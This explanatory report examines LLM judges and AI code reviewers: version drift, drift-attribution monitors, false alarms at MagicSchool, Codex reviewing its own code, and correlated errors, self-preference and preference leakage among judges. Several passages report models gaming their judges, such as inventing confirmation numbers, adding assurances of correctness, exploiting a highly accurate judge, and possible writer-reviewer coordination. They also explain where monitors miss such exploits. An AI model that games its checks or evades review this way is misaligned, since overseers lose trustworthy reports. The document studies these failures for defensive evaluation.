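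Shi and colleagues checked their judges on recent outputs. They took responses from the policy after two updates and had the original and updated judges pick the best response to each of 2,000 prompts. In comparisons by GPT-4, the updated judges' picks won more often with each update. This is evidence against rapid self-deception, but it covers only two updates, and the check would miss any fault that GPT-4 also overlooks. Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited iterations may lead to over-optimization.

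The labeling method can determine whether the judge improves or deteriorates. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents *SAVE*, a system in which the judge trains on the policy's responses using its own scores as labels. The judge also learns to predict the average score for each prompt. The system uses responses that score well above the prediction as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and ignores the rest. The table compares SAVE with simpler ways of labeling the same kind of data, using the judge's average accuracy on six benchmarks when the policy was Qwen3-4B.

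| Judge training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 76.0 |
| More training on a fixed set of preferences | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring response against lowest-scoring | 76.1 |
| Responses above the group's average score against those below | 68.6 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |
| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.5 |

The worst method lost more than seven points, while the best gained 1.3. Comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses brought almost no overall gain, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the judge learning to reward superficial differences when the two responses are equally correct or equally wrong.

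The last two rows show how much the judge gained from a policy that kept changing, which was 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.3 with a weaker policy, Qwen2.5-3B. These small gains support training on current outputs, but all six benchmarks are fixed, so, like VerifyBench in the Cooper experiment, they can't show whether the judge had begun to approve the policy's newest mistakes.

Results were worse in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, who compared their own method with an earlier one that retrains the judge on the policy's outputs using synthetic labels. In three of four comparisons, the earlier method produced a worse policy than training against a fixed judge. On summaries from the 1-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 57.1%, with wide variation between runs, compared with 62.9% for the fixed judge. The researchers wrote their own version of the earlier method because they found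 no public code, so the original might do better.

The clearest evidence that updates can keep a judge accurate comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, one model learns to compare pairs of responses and write critiques of them, while another, called MetaRM, scores the critiques. The researchers updated one copy of MetaRM throughout training, using human critiques as a reference, and froze another. Both copies started with similar accuracy, but as the first model's critiques changed, the updated copy stayed accurate and the frozen one gradually got worse. Only part of the training data had human critiques, and MetaRM supplied scores for the rest.

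None of these studies ran the same system with and without outside labels for long enough to see whether the judge and policy would drift together. In the earlier experiments by Rentschler and Roberts, a model that judged its own math solutions improved at first and collapsed only after much longer training, so success in two updates is weak evidence that the twentieth will succeed. Drift is also hardest to rule out on open-ended instructions, where label-free updating is most useful, because no program can check the answers and the reported improvements in the policies depend on the verdicts of other language models. Label-free updating is less useful on math problems, because a program that checks the answers can also supply the reward almost as well as Cooper's judge did.

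## A judge that changes without notice

When a support agent's average score drops from 5.0 to 4.7 in a week, either the agent has become worse or the judge has become harsher. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a good agent or leave a bad one running. A judge that runs on a vendor's model can cause this confusion, unlike the fine-tuned judges in Singh and colleagues' study, whose weights stayed fixed.

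Sometimes the model changes while its name stays the same. In October, Google (2026) announced that it now routes requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Other changes may go unannounced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers tracked the probabilities that each model gave to its next token and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with public weights, where customers might expect more stability. When the researchers asked about the changes, two providers said they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

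### How far a new version moves the scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
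| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched judges from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would record a drop of about three quarters of a standard deviation in its students' writing scores, even if the essays were the same. Agreement statistics such as correlation can hide this kind of difference, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's.

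Researchers in educational measurement have long documented the same kind of drift in human markers. Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 fixed essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. With 100 human-scored essays, a school could also remove almost all of the false 133-point decline by subtracting each version's average error.

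That correction works only if the new judge ranks items much as the old one did. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can differ:

- **Origin:** scores move up or down together, and a team can convert old scores into new ones.
- **Order:** some items trade places, so the team has to rescore the old items with the new judge.
- **Resolution:** the judge gives nearly everything the same score, and the team should not use it for that job.

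One study tested old and new versions of three open-weight models on proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in scoring proposals higher overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 distinguished much less between proposals than the version before it, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Switching to it would have changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It also still distinguished good items from bad ones in a code-review task, so a team has to test a new judge on the task it will judge.

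Zhang and Yang propose auditing each new judge version with about 200 calls on labeled items before it scores anything important. The choice of items affects the result. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on their audit set, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals. They had constructed half of the audit set to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. A newer judge is also not necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain in accuracy between adjacent releases of the MiniMax models.

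### Separating a worse product from a changed judge

A team that knows when its judge will change can compare the two versions once. If the vendor gives no notice, the team has to keep checking. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li describes a monitor for this situation, which builds on an ordinary product monitor. In the ordinary part, a cheap judge scores every interaction, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off if quality falls on any rubric in any topic. Li adds a second alarm for the strong judge itself:

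1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of anchor items. The strong judge scores them too, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
2. At regular intervals, the system picks one anchor item at random and the current judge scores it again.
3. A running statistic bets that the gap has changed. It grows when the new gaps support the bet and shrinks when they don't.
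4. If the statistic reaches a threshold, the judge alarm goes off.
5. A rule compares the two alarms and returns "none", "system" (the product changed) or "judge".

Let y be the judge's score for an anchor item and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. The method rescales the gap to

g = (y − h + 1)/2,

which is 0.5 when the judge and the human agree. Let g₀ be the average of g at the start. To detect a harsher judge, the system multiplies the running statistic, which begins at 1, by

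e = 1 + λ(g₀ − g)

each time the judge rescores an anchor item. A second statistic reverses the sign to detect a more lenient judge. The size of the bet, λ, can depend only on earlier gaps.

If the judge has not changed, e averages exactly 1, so the statistic behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. With R rubrics and two directions, there are 2R such games. A threshold of 2R/α therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm below α, even if the team checks the statistic after every item.

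For example, with one rubric and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is 2/0.05 = 40. Suppose the judge becomes 0.10 harsher on every item. The rescaled gap g then falls by half that, 0.05. With a bet of 1, each anchor item multiplies the statistic by 1.05, so the statistic passes 40 after 76 items (1.05⁷⁶ ≈ 40.8). If one interaction in ten includes an anchor item, this takes 760 interactions.

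A larger bet can reach the threshold in fewer items. If g₀ is 0.5, the largest bet that can never push the statistic below zero is 2, which would reach the threshold after 39 items. But real gaps vary from item to item, and a larger bet also makes the statistic fall further when an item counts against it. The method therefore sets λ from the size and variability of past gaps.

A harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may go off before the judge alarm. If it does, the monitoring system waits for a set number of interactions, called the guard window. The verdict is "judge" if the judge alarm goes off before the window closes, and "system" if it doesn't. The verdict is also "judge" if only the judge alarm goes off, and "none" if neither does.

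### How well the attribution worked

Li tested the method on two existing datasets with human ratings, one of assistant responses and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. In the main setup, the judge rescored one of 200 anchor items after every fifth interaction.

In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on responses, after a median of 498 interactions, and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 anchor items and one rescoring per 20 interactions, it detected the change in just 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. It never blamed the product, but this is partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores, and this change mostly raised them. (Anyone who repeats the test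 now will get a different judge, since Google sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to its successor.)

Giving the original judge a stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it lowered most scores and could set off the product alarm. With a guard window of 300 interactions, the method returned the intended verdict in 110 of 120 runs on responses and in every run on summaries. *Who Drifted* reports the summary result as 240 of 240, but its table lists only 120 runs at that setting. With a window of 50, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of the 120 runs on responses.

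In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and the intended verdict was still "judge". This is reasonable because a team can't trust a score from a judge that has just changed, but it can hide a real decline until the team repairs the judge. When only the product declined, the method reported it in 41 of 60 runs on responses and 56 of 60 on summaries. For most of the declines it missed, the method gave the verdict "none".

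The two alarms also need to gather evidence at comparable rates. In a simulated judge change on responses, with 50 anchor items and one rescoring per 20 interactions, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product monitor accumulated evidence from the harsher judge faster than the anchor items could reveal that the judge had changed. Adding product monitoring without adding checks on the judge can therefore make wrong attributions more likely.

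Li compared the betting statistic with a z-test on recent gaps, repeated after every new score at the 5% level, which *Who Drifted* describes as standard industry practice. In streams where nothing changed, the repeated test raised a false alarm 75% of the time on responses and 67% on summaries, compared with 3% for the betting statistic on both. The 5% limit applies to a single test. The chance of at least one false alarm grows as the test is repeated, even though tests on overlapping windows are not independent. For 20 independent tests, it would be 64%.

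The main setup cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score everything. The cheap judge contributed 0.125, the strong judge's sample about 0.30, and the anchor items about 0.20. The wider guard window raised the total to roughly 0.7 on responses. These figures cover only calls to the judges, not the human work of labeling the anchor items.

The method can also miss some changes in the judge, because it tracks the average gap. Suppose a judge used to give half the anchor items 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and now gives all of them 0.5. Its scores no longer separate good work from bad, but the average gap is the same, so the statistic has no tendency to grow. A team could catch this by also checking how much the scores vary and whether their order still matches the human labels. Another weakness, Li notes, is that the statistic combines all topics, so a change that affects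 only coding questions, for example, is harder to detect.

### Why fixed items cannot reveal gaming

Li's method can separate the two causes because the product can't affect the anchor items. For the same reason, it can't detect an agent that has learned to exploit an unchanged judge. When the imaginary shop's agent quotes invented confirmation numbers, the judge's scores for old transcripts stay the same and its scores for new ones rise. Neither alarm goes off, so the method returns the verdict "none".

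Adding a transcript with an invented number to the anchor set would not set off the alarm. The judge would overrate that transcript from the start, so the error would already be part of g₀, and the statistic responds only to changes. Someone who read the initial gaps might notice it, but only if the team had thought of this trick in advance.

High accuracy on a fixed test does not protect a judge from exploitation either. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models on math problems with LLM judges supplying the reward. On hard problems, the models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs. That judge was built from a less accurate model, which they exploited in only one run.

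To detect gaming, people have to label some of the agent's current outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a simple test that uses these labels. A team first uses labeled outputs from an earlier version of the agent to learn a function f that converts the judge's score S into the true score it usually corresponds to. When the agent changes, people label a random sample of its new outputs, and the team checks whether the average of Y − f(S) is still zero, where Y is the new label. A negative average means that the judge now overrates the agent. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels for each new version or time period.

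They tried this on five chatbot configurations that answered 4,961 real users' prompts. The function learned from one configuration stayed accurate on average for three of the others. It failed for the fourth, which they had set up to be unhelpful. Its true scores were 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores instead of people, and nobody had optimized the unhelpful configuration to fool the judge. The experiment shows that the test can catch a large, obvious failure, but not how well it catches subtle gaming.

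Rare exploits are harder to find. If Y − f(S) has a standard deviation of 0.2, a sample of 200 labels estimates its average to within about 0.03. An exploit that inflates the score by 0.8 in 2% of conversations moves the average by 0.016, so the test would probably miss it. But the sample would contain about four of those conversations, and a person could find them by reading the conversations where Y and f(S) differ most.

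The table shows what a team would expect to measure if only one thing changed.

| Cause | Judge's scores on new outputs | Judge's scores on anchor items | Judge's scores minus human labels on new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gets worse | Fall | No change | No change |
| Judge gets harsher | Fall | Fall | Falls |
| Agent exploits the judge | Rise | No change | Rises |

Fresh labels can also reveal staleness, but a team still needs the anchor items to tell whether the judge has changed or the same judge is failing on new material.

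### False alarms at MagicSchool

A more immediate problem for some teams is that most of their alarms are false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools and has millions of teachers among its users. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as factual errors, unearned praise or mishandling of a student in crisis. Analysts review the flags and decide whether the product needs to change, and the company also uses the verdicts to check new products before launch. A separate system moderates live conversations, and the judges don't block anything in them.

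When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate before they could confirm that the product was fine. Over six months, the judges also reported about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not corroborate 94% of those failures. The second model can be wrong too, so the 94% suggests that the flags were unreliable but is not an exact false-alarm rate.

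When real failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. The company's benchmark has 2,482 synthetic cases, so running all 21 judges on it produces about 52,000 verdicts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 520 of those would be false flags, while the final audit confirmed only 43 flags as real.

The team made three kinds of changes, in different combinations for different judges:

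- **Repeated runs:** most judges now examine a case up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost down.
- **Choice of model:** instead of using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for everything, the team chose a model for each judge. GPT-5.4, for example, now checks for math errors and cut-off responses.
- **Softer rubrics:** new instructions tell judges to pass borderline cases, to ignore isolated lapses, or to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it on one item in a checklist.

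The old rubric for unearned praise, for example, could fail a response that contained three phrases of praise, even if it also corrected the student's work. The new rubric fails a response only if it contains at least five such phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

| Results on the benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
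| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False flags fell by 99%, and the judges also found more real failures. The precision figures are less certain because the team audited the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but checked all the later ones by hand. It also chose the new settings using the same benchmark, so precision on new cases may be lower.

The team did not test the three changes separately, but its records suggest that the rubrics helped most. If repeated runs made independent mistakes, requiring three failures would cut a 10% false-alarm rate to 0.1%. In an early trial with three of the judges, this requirement reduced flags by only about 40%, probably because the same model tends to repeat the same mistake. Repeated runs would therefore be weak protection against a vendor's upgrade, since a new model that consistently misreads good answers will fail them every time.

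A judge that passes everything raises no false alarms, so the team also needed evidence that it had not made the judges too lenient. It built a set of 570 synthetic severe failures, 12 to 79 per judge, and had people review every case. The judges for the most serious problems had to catch every failure in their sets. This requirement ruled out one draft of the student-safety rubric, which passed a response that answered a student's academic question but ignored clear signs of distress. With the final settings, all 21 judges caught every severe case. Before, the weakest judge had caught 73%.

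If a judge is tested on only 12 severe cases, a perfect result is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%. The team also deliberately left out borderline cases, so the set can't show how many moderate failures the judges now miss. Those are the failures that softer rubrics are most likely to let through.

The team could detect judge drift by rerunning both sets regularly. A harsher judge would flag more of the benchmark, and a much more lenient one would start to miss severe failures. But the cases in both sets are fixed, so they can't reveal new kinds of failure in the products' current outputs. MagicSchool relies on user reports to find those.

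## One model that writes code and reviews it

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same underlying model to write code and review it, so the agent and its judge can change at once. Usually, a vendor's upgrade to a judge leaves the agent unchanged. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built the reviewer and how well it catches Codex's own mistakes.

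The reviewer reads pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval. OpenAI runs it on all its own pull requests, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside users. It can search the whole codebase and run code. With that access, a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than one that read only the changed lines. The reviewer leaves comments and the author decides whether to act on them, so it is a weaker gate than a test that blocks a change automatically.

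Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 public pull requests that AI agents had written and AI tools had reviewed. These were only 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they identified. In 84% of the AI-reviewed pull requests, the same product wrote and reviewed the code.

### Two checkers for two jobs

OpenAI also uses automated checks while it trains Codex to write code, and it keeps them separate from the reviewer it ships. The two have different priorities. For the shipped reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues give the value of a comment as

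P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a cost. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p), so it is worth making only if p is above about 21%.

In training, no person has to read the flags. If a false alarm counts as one lost minute and checking counts as none, the threshold falls below 2%, so the training checks can flag almost anything suspicious. They can also use extra information about the task, while the shipped reviewer often has to infer what the author wanted from an incomplete description.

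OpenAI's other reason is the risk of over-optimization. A model trained hard to satisfy a checker may pick up habits that score well with it, such as writing overly cautious or stylized code. The same checker would tend to approve those habits when reviewing the finished code, whereas a separately trained reviewer might flag them. But that reviewer still isn't independent of the writer, because they share an underlying model and probably many of its misconceptions.

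### Whether the review holds up

OpenAI compared the reviewer's performance on code written by Codex and by people.

| Measure | Codex-written code | Human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that receive a comment | 36% | Not reported |
| Comments that lead to a code change | 46% | 53% |
| Known bugs found when the reviewer has less compute | Falls faster | Falls more slowly |

Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. They concede there is "no clean direct measurement of this" and use these comparisons as a substitute. Because the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on both kinds of code, they conclude that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened.

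The figures are compatible with that conclusion, but also with some less reassuring situations. The percentage of comments that lead to a change shows how useful the comments are. It doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, and missed bugs are what a shared blind spot would produce. Suppose the reviewer leaves 100 comments on each kind of code, and authors fix exactly the real bugs it points out. If it finds 53 of 60 bugs in human-written code and 46 of 150 in Codex-written code, the percentages will match the published 53% and 46%, but the reviewer will have missed 12% of the bugs in the human-written code and 69% of those in the Codex-written code.

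The seven-point difference is hard to interpret too. Comments on Codex-written code may be wrong more often, or people who asked an agent for a change may know the code less well and ignore more good advice. Authors often use Codex to make the corrections as well, so a change shows that somebody accepted a comment but doesn't establish that the comment was right.

The compute test measures missed bugs. The researchers took bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then gave a newer reviewer different amounts of compute to find them again. Even with a small budget, the newer reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But it consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code dropped faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ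 in how hard they are to verify. Possibly, Codex has already avoided the bugs its model can easily notice, so the remaining ones take more reasoning to find. Either way, a team that cuts the review budget to save money would miss more bugs, especially in Codex-written code.

This test also leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed. To include those, a team needs to use bugs that were discovered some other way. OpenAI describes a test of this kind in a customer story about the monitoring company Datadog. Datadog's engineers reconstructed pull requests that had passed review and later contributed to incidents, then ran Codex on each one. The same test on changes written by Codex would show directly which bugs Codex misses in its own code.

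Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, reports later OpenAI tests in which the reviewer found 98% of required problems when developers gave it written rules for their codebase, compared with 58.3% without them. The tests used known violations of those rules and did not compare Codex-written with human-written code. Srikanth also reports that weekly pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, so people have less time to catch what the reviewer misses.

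Public GitHub data shows no sign that AI reviewers are more lenient toward their own product's code, but it can't rule this out. For three of the four products that both write and review code, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the average number of comments was 58–65% higher on the product's own pull requests. Most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests with many comments. The researchers didn't check whether the comments were correct.

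### Four problems with one name

People sometimes describe the risk in such a system as collusion, but the word covers four different problems:

- **Correlated error:** the writer and the reviewer tend to be wrong about the same things.
- **Self-preference:** a judge overrates work because its own model wrote it.
- **Preference leakage:** a judge overrates a model that learned from data written by the judge or a related model.
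- **Coordination:** the writer and the reviewer act so that bad work passes.

Only coordination is collusion in the strict sense, and it can be a learned habit as well as a deliberate plan. The other three can let through just as many bugs without any tendency to cooperate.

### Correlated error

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same bugs as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same bugs, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% still get through. For intermediate cases, let m be the share that each reviewer misses and φ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

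m² + φm(1 − m).

| Correlation between misses (φ) | Bugs missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.34 | 41 |
| 0.53 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 |

The middle rows use correlations from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The correlations may differ in code review, but the example shows that even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit of a second opinion.

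*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public benchmark collection. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

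Kim and colleagues also tested using one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge marks a wrong answer correct whenever it gave the same one, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. A model that graded its own answers this way would score 100%, however many were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much such similarity affects a judge's scores. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

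κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should agree 82% of the time by chance (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer.

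Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it. After the researchers controlled for each model's real accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

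Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. They could not test whether similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

These studies used questions with fixed answers. Code review offers more ways to find an error, and a model can recognize many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 of their own programs, each with a security flaw that a formal verification tool had proved. The models flagged 70 (79%), so they don't miss every error they make when writing code. But this result probably overstates how well they review code. The researchers told them to look for security problems and every program had one, so a reviewer that flagged everything would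 have scored 100%.

### Self-preference

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one may be biased, or the question may simply be too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations in three steps:

1. They found cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured how strongly the judge favored its own.
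2. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and repeated the comparison.
3. They subtracted the second result from the first.

The preference left after the subtraction depends on who wrote the answer. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, it was only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. The rest also appeared when the judge had no answer of its own in the comparison.

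The tests included short programming tasks with 11 judges. Before the correction, the judges gave their own failed programs an average probability of 15–50% of being the better one. After it, the excess probability they gave their own work ranged from −0.4 to 10.3 percentage points and was statistically significant for seven judges. The largest Qwen model had the largest excess. Some models therefore show self-preference in code, but much less than the uncorrected figures suggest.

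Judges can favor other models from their own family as well as themselves. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this family preference in panels where no judge scored its own answers. Accounting for the probability that each judge's model assigned to the text removed 61% of the effect, so part of it may be a preference for familiar wording.

A detailed rubric may leave judges less room to favor their own model family. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two families used a rubric to grade answers from both, and the average scores they gave the two families differed by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment used only one model per family, so it could easily have missed a bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also found no judge that met its criterion for favoring its own family.

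### Preference leakage

A judge can favor a model with no obvious connection to it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

Their leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time under the GPT-4o judge and 40% under the Gemini judge. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the result for this student is 20%. The leakage score is the average of this result and the corresponding one for Gemini's student. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B as the student.

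| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| A closely related model from the judge's family | 8.9% |
| A more distant model from the judge's family | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened when the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model, but GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias when paired with each other. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as math, and usually larger on programming and writing.

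The judges couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students, with accuracy between 30% and 53%. But a small classifier trained to do this identified the right student out of three 82% of the time, so the answers carried recognizable traces. Style was one of them. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

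The training method also affected the leakage score, which fell to 5.2% when the original models only ranked pairs of answers for training instead of writing answers for the student to copy. Preferences can still pass through verdicts alone. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge's traits can reach a model through the scores the judge gives during training.

Instructing the judge to be fair did not help. Li and colleagues used human-labeled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favored its students than their opponents. The instruction changed the difference from 17.8 to 18.3 points, while adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

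### Coordination

Experiments have shown that a model can learn habits that get bad work past its own checks. Rentschler and Roberts's self-judging math model did this by including assurances that its work was correct. Rewarding the writer for approval was enough to produce the habit, without any hidden messages between writer and judge.

Deliberate coordination would require the writer to produce bad work expecting the reviewer to approve it, or the reviewer to approve work it has identified as bad. There is no public evidence of this between a coding agent in use and its reviewer. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face examined collaboration among agents in the same evaluation, which differs from collaboration between an agent and its reviewer.

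The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a bug that a reviewer lets through on purpose looks the same in the records as one it overlooks. One way to investigate is to show the model the same code in another setting. If it still can't find the bug, a blind spot explains the approval. If it finds the bug easily, it had the ability to catch it during review, but may still have missed it by failing to apply what it knows. The models in *Broken by Default*, for example, recognized most of the flaws in their own programs when asked, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they had written those flaws on purpose.

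### A reviewer from another developer

The usual remedy for all four problems is a judge from a different developer, but it works better for some than for others.

Using a different model as the reviewer is most effective against self-preference. *CoEval* (2026) excludes every judge from the same vendor as the model under test. But the judges in Goel and colleagues' study favored any model whose errors resembled their own, including models from other developers, and excluding judges by vendor can't prevent that.

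The remedy is less reliable against preference leakage. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the students were Mistral and Qwen models and the judges came from OpenAI, Google and Meta, so no judge shared a developer with a student. The leakage depended on which model had generated the students' training data, and companies rarely disclose that. A team can at least use one judge for training and another for evaluation, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does. The paper notes that this separation covers only the experiment, because both judges may have learned from the same data before it began.

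For correlated errors, the evidence comes mostly from panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ̄, their votes carry as much information as

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

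independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time.

Other panels had the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes.

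Such a panel can still be useful, depending on the alternative. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members, but Kohli's did no better than its best judge on one dataset and clearly worse on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick the correct answer.

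Two experiments tested the remedy on reviewing. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. A lightweight model from Google did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Song had to exclude one batch of same-model reviews because its origin was uncertain, and could not verify the rest against raw output, so the comparison needs repeating.

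Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the more direct test in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using two models, one of which was GPT-5.5 running in Codex. Each model wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution and returned a final version, which the researchers ran against hidden tests.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
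|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
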